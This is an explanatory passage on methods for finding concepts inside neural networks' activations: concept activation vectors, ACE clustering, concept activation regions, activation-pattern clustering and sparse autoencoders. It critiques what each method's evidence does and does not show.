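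A CAV requires a flat boundary, but the concept's examples don't have to form a compact group. For the cats and dogs on their two parallel lines, the CAV would point straight from one line to the other, although the distance ratio is only 1.08. The linear classifier produces a vector even if no flat boundary separates the concept, or if it is trained on two sets of random photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore typically train 500 CAVs per concept, each against a different random set, and reject the concept if the average score doesn't differ clearly from 0.5. This test rejected "dotted" in a layer where the concept had scored highly for zebras.

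A concept activation vector (CAV) that passes testing may still represent something other than the concept it is named for. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the three most similar showed pinstripes, so the vector may represent suits more than chief executives.

### Clusters of image pieces

A person has to choose a concept before computing its CAV. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a method that finds concepts by clustering instead. ACE takes 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and divides each one three separate times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, which gives 7,250 pieces of different sizes. It enlarges each piece to the input size of Inception v3, records the piece's activations in a late layer, and groups the pieces by these activations with k-means. It then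 removes the pieces far from their cluster's centre, treats each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

ACE therefore depends on compact clusters as well as a flat boundary. If the pieces formed a continuum, k-means would still divide them into groups, and ACE would output each group as a separate concept.

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to judge the clusters but didn't test for gaps between them. Participants saw six pieces, one from a different cluster, and found the odd one 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When participants described a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym.

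This is good evidence that pieces with similar activations look alike, at least after outliers are removed. We can learn little from it about whether a concept forms one group across classes, because ACE handles one class at a time and never compares the wheels of police vans with those of bicycles. The clusters can still reveal what a network relies on. For basketball, the most important cluster contained players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected.

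### One concept in several regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object that nothing in training requires a concept to have a flat boundary if it isn't a class. In their example, the last layer of a classifier has to separate tigers, lions, cows and zebras, but the concept "striped" includes both tigers and zebras. If tigers and zebras lie at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, a straight line can't separate the striped animals from the rest, just as it couldn't separate the four clumps of cats and dogs.

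The problem depends on the number of dimensions. If the four class means formed a tetrahedron, as they do under neural collapse, a flat boundary could separate any two from the other two.

Their alternative, the *concept activation region* (CAR), compares how densely examples with and without the concept surround a point h:

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, p) over examples p with the concept − average of κ(h, n) over examples n without it.

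Here κ is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones, for instance exp(−d²) at distance d. With the animals at (±1, ±1), the two averages at the tigers' corner are 0.50 and 0.02, so ρ is 0.48. At the lions' corner, ρ is −0.48. ρ is positive in two separate areas, one around the tigers and one around the zebras. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a support vector classifier, which draws a similar curved boundary from fewer examples.

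A CAR requires only that neighbouring examples tend to have the same concept label. If examples with the concept were scattered singly among examples without it, ρ would stay near zero and the classifier would fail on new examples.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared CARs with CAVs on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, training each concept classifier on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without. On new examples, CARs were substantially more accurate than CAVs, especially in the deeper layers. They point out that those layers have fewer activations, which makes a flat boundary harder to find.

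They also computed a score for each pair of class and concept, and correlated it with the true share of the class that has the concept:

| Data | Example of a concept | Correlation, CAR | Correlation, CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | loop | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | fusion beats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | wing colour | 0.86 | 0.52 |

CARs do better in the table partly because the two scores measure different things. The CAR score is the share of a class's examples that lie in the concept's region, so it estimates the true share. The CAV score is the share of examples for which a step towards the concept would raise the probability of the class. The heartbeat network has only two classes, normal and abnormal. If its last layer is linear, as is usual, a step towards the concept changes the probability in the same direction for every heartbeat, so the CAV score can only be 0 or 1,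 whatever the true share.

The concepts were also closely tied to the classes, since which digit an image shows normally determines whether it has a loop. If the last layer puts each digit in its own group, a CAR classifier only has to learn which groups have loops. The control with random groups of classes would show how much this matters.

In another of their examples, a network trained to predict deaths from prostate cancer separated patients by the grade doctors give the tumour, with 90 to 100% accuracy, although the grade was not one of its inputs. This example needs a different control, which is to run the same test on the raw inputs. The test might succeed there too, because the grade follows from two other scores that the network did receive.

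### Clusters of whole inputs

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, cluster whole inputs without labels or examples of a concept. For a convolutional layer, they usually average each feature over all positions in the image. They then divide each unit's activations by their largest absolute value and run HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically and leaves isolated points out.

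The first layer of a small digit classifier had separate clusters for 1s that lean left, lean right or stand upright. A late layer of a ResNet-50 had a cluster of pictures of people holding fish. Nearly all of ImageNet's training pictures of tench, a kind of fish, show somebody holding one, so the network may have learned the setting instead of the fish.

Such a cluster shows that some inputs lie close together in the rescaled activations, but not necessarily in the original feature space. In the example of the cats and dogs on two lines, rescaling would shrink the long axis from 20 units to 1 and raise the distance ratio from 1.08 to about 6.

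The processing also affects the number of clusters. In an early layer of Inception v3, pictures with artificial white backgrounds formed three clusters when the researchers used each feature's average, but shared one cluster with other bright pictures when the researchers used each feature's maximum. Larger input samples generally gave more clusters.

A missing cluster is weak evidence too, because the sample may contain too few examples of the concept, or the examples may be spread out. A cluster also doesn't prove that the network uses what its members have in common. Eight machine learning practitioners mostly agreed on names for a selection of clusters, but their agreement shows only that people see the same thing in the pictures. Bäuerle and colleagues say that the method can't give a complete list of a network's concepts or serve as a quantitative evaluation.

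### Concepts that add up

A photograph can show a dog, snow and a fence, but a standard clustering puts it in one group at most. ACE partly avoids this problem by cutting photographs into pieces, although one piece can still be both striped and yellow. Schwalbe describes a second family of methods for finding concepts, *matrix factorisation*, which writes each activation vector as a sum of parts. The idea is that a concept is a direction, and that an input's activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present.

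Suppose a layer has two units. A text in French adds 4 to the first, and a text about football adds 4 to the second:

| Text | Activations |
|---|---|
| Neither French nor about football | (0, 0) |
| French, not about football | (4, 0) |
| About football, not French | (0, 4) |
| French and about football | (4, 4) |

If the four combinations of language and topic are equally common, a flat boundary can separate the texts perfectly by either concept, but clustering does worse. With two clusters, k-means can split the texts by language or by topic with equal error. Either split has an ARI of 1 with one concept and about 0 with the other. Four clusters recover all the combinations, but their ARI with each concept is only 0.5. No single cluster represents either concept, because a text such as a French report on a football match belongs to both.

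With 20 independent concepts of this kind, each present in half the texts, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. In a sample of 10,000 texts, nearly every text would have a unique combination, and the distance ratio for each concept would be about 1.05. A linear probe could still identify all 20 concepts. If networks work this way, clustering a layer can fail even though the layer represents every concept.

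### Sparse autoencoders

Finding the directions is difficult because a layer may represent more concepts than it has activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that looks for them without labels. It turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers f, most of them zero, and rebuilds x as

x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b,

where the directions dᵢ and the vector b are learned. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in f. Each direction, together with its entry in f, is called a *feature*.

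*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) studied an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. The SAE had about 16,000 features, and each token activated 41 of them on average. A token therefore belongs to about 41 overlapping sets, one for each feature it activates.

Such a set may or may not match a human concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly strong kinds of match, called detection, separation and approximation. They also show that finding the best unit for each concept can produce different pairs from finding the best concept for each unit.

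Features can also be grouped by their directions, which would give groups of concepts instead of groups of inputs. Li and colleagues first grouped features only by whether they were active in the same 256-token stretches of 50,000 documents. They then grouped the features by the angles between their directions and compared the two results. Features for computer code and mathematics, for example, tended to be active together and to point in similar directions. The agreement between the groupings was 954 standard deviations above chance. This rules out luck, but with thousands of features even a weak relation can be that far above chance.

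Their other results are less clear. In relations such as man to woman and king to queen, the four points should form a parallelogram, but the researchers found mostly noise when they searched the SAE features for this shape. Parallelograms did appear in the model's own activations after a projection removed irrelevant differences such as word length. The researchers fitted that projection to known relations, so it needs testing on relations they didn't use to fit it. They also report that features cluster most strongly in the middle layers. This is inconsistent with their description of their measure as lower in those layers, since the measure, as they define it, rises with clustering.

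Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer a reason why related features lie close together. They trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which words, out of 10,000, occur in a passage. When there are more words than dimensions, the words' directions overlap, so the presence of "December" also raises the autoencoder's estimate that "Christmas" occurs. This overlap causes errors when the words are unrelated but improves the estimates when they often occur together. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as sports and proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them.

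The clusters appear in UMAP plots, and this autoencoder is far simpler than a language model. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that word co-occurrence explains much of the hierarchy in language models, so features may cluster because their words often appear together.

### Curves and regions

Some concepts may be represented as curves rather than as single directions or separate groups. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the days of the week lie around a closed curve in Llama 3.1 8B, and that temperatures and ages also follow curves. Moving the activations gradually from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday" smoothly changed the model's next-word probabilities, so the positions in between affect its output.

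An SAE could describe such a curve with a few directions that together span it, or give each stretch a separate feature. Bhalla and colleagues report that actual SAEs mix the two, with many redundant features that cover overlapping stretches. As a result, no single feature represents the whole concept. This could also explain why SAEs trained from different random starts learn different features, since a curve can be divided in many ways.

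In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) combine clusters with directions by describing an activation vector as the centre of a region plus a shift along up to ten directions specific to that region. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions covered broad themes such as films, while others covered a single word such as "in". Most of Gemma's regions covered individual words, and most of Llama's covered themes. In most of their tests, pushing activations towards a region's centre was more effective than using SAE features at changing the models' output in the intended way.

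That result makes the regions useful, but it doesn't prove that gaps separate them. The fitting starts from k-means and would also divide an evenly filled space into regions. Shafran and colleagues observe that a concept such as emotion spreads over several neighbouring regions. A search for density peaks in the same activations could show whether those regions are separate groups or parts of one continuous area.
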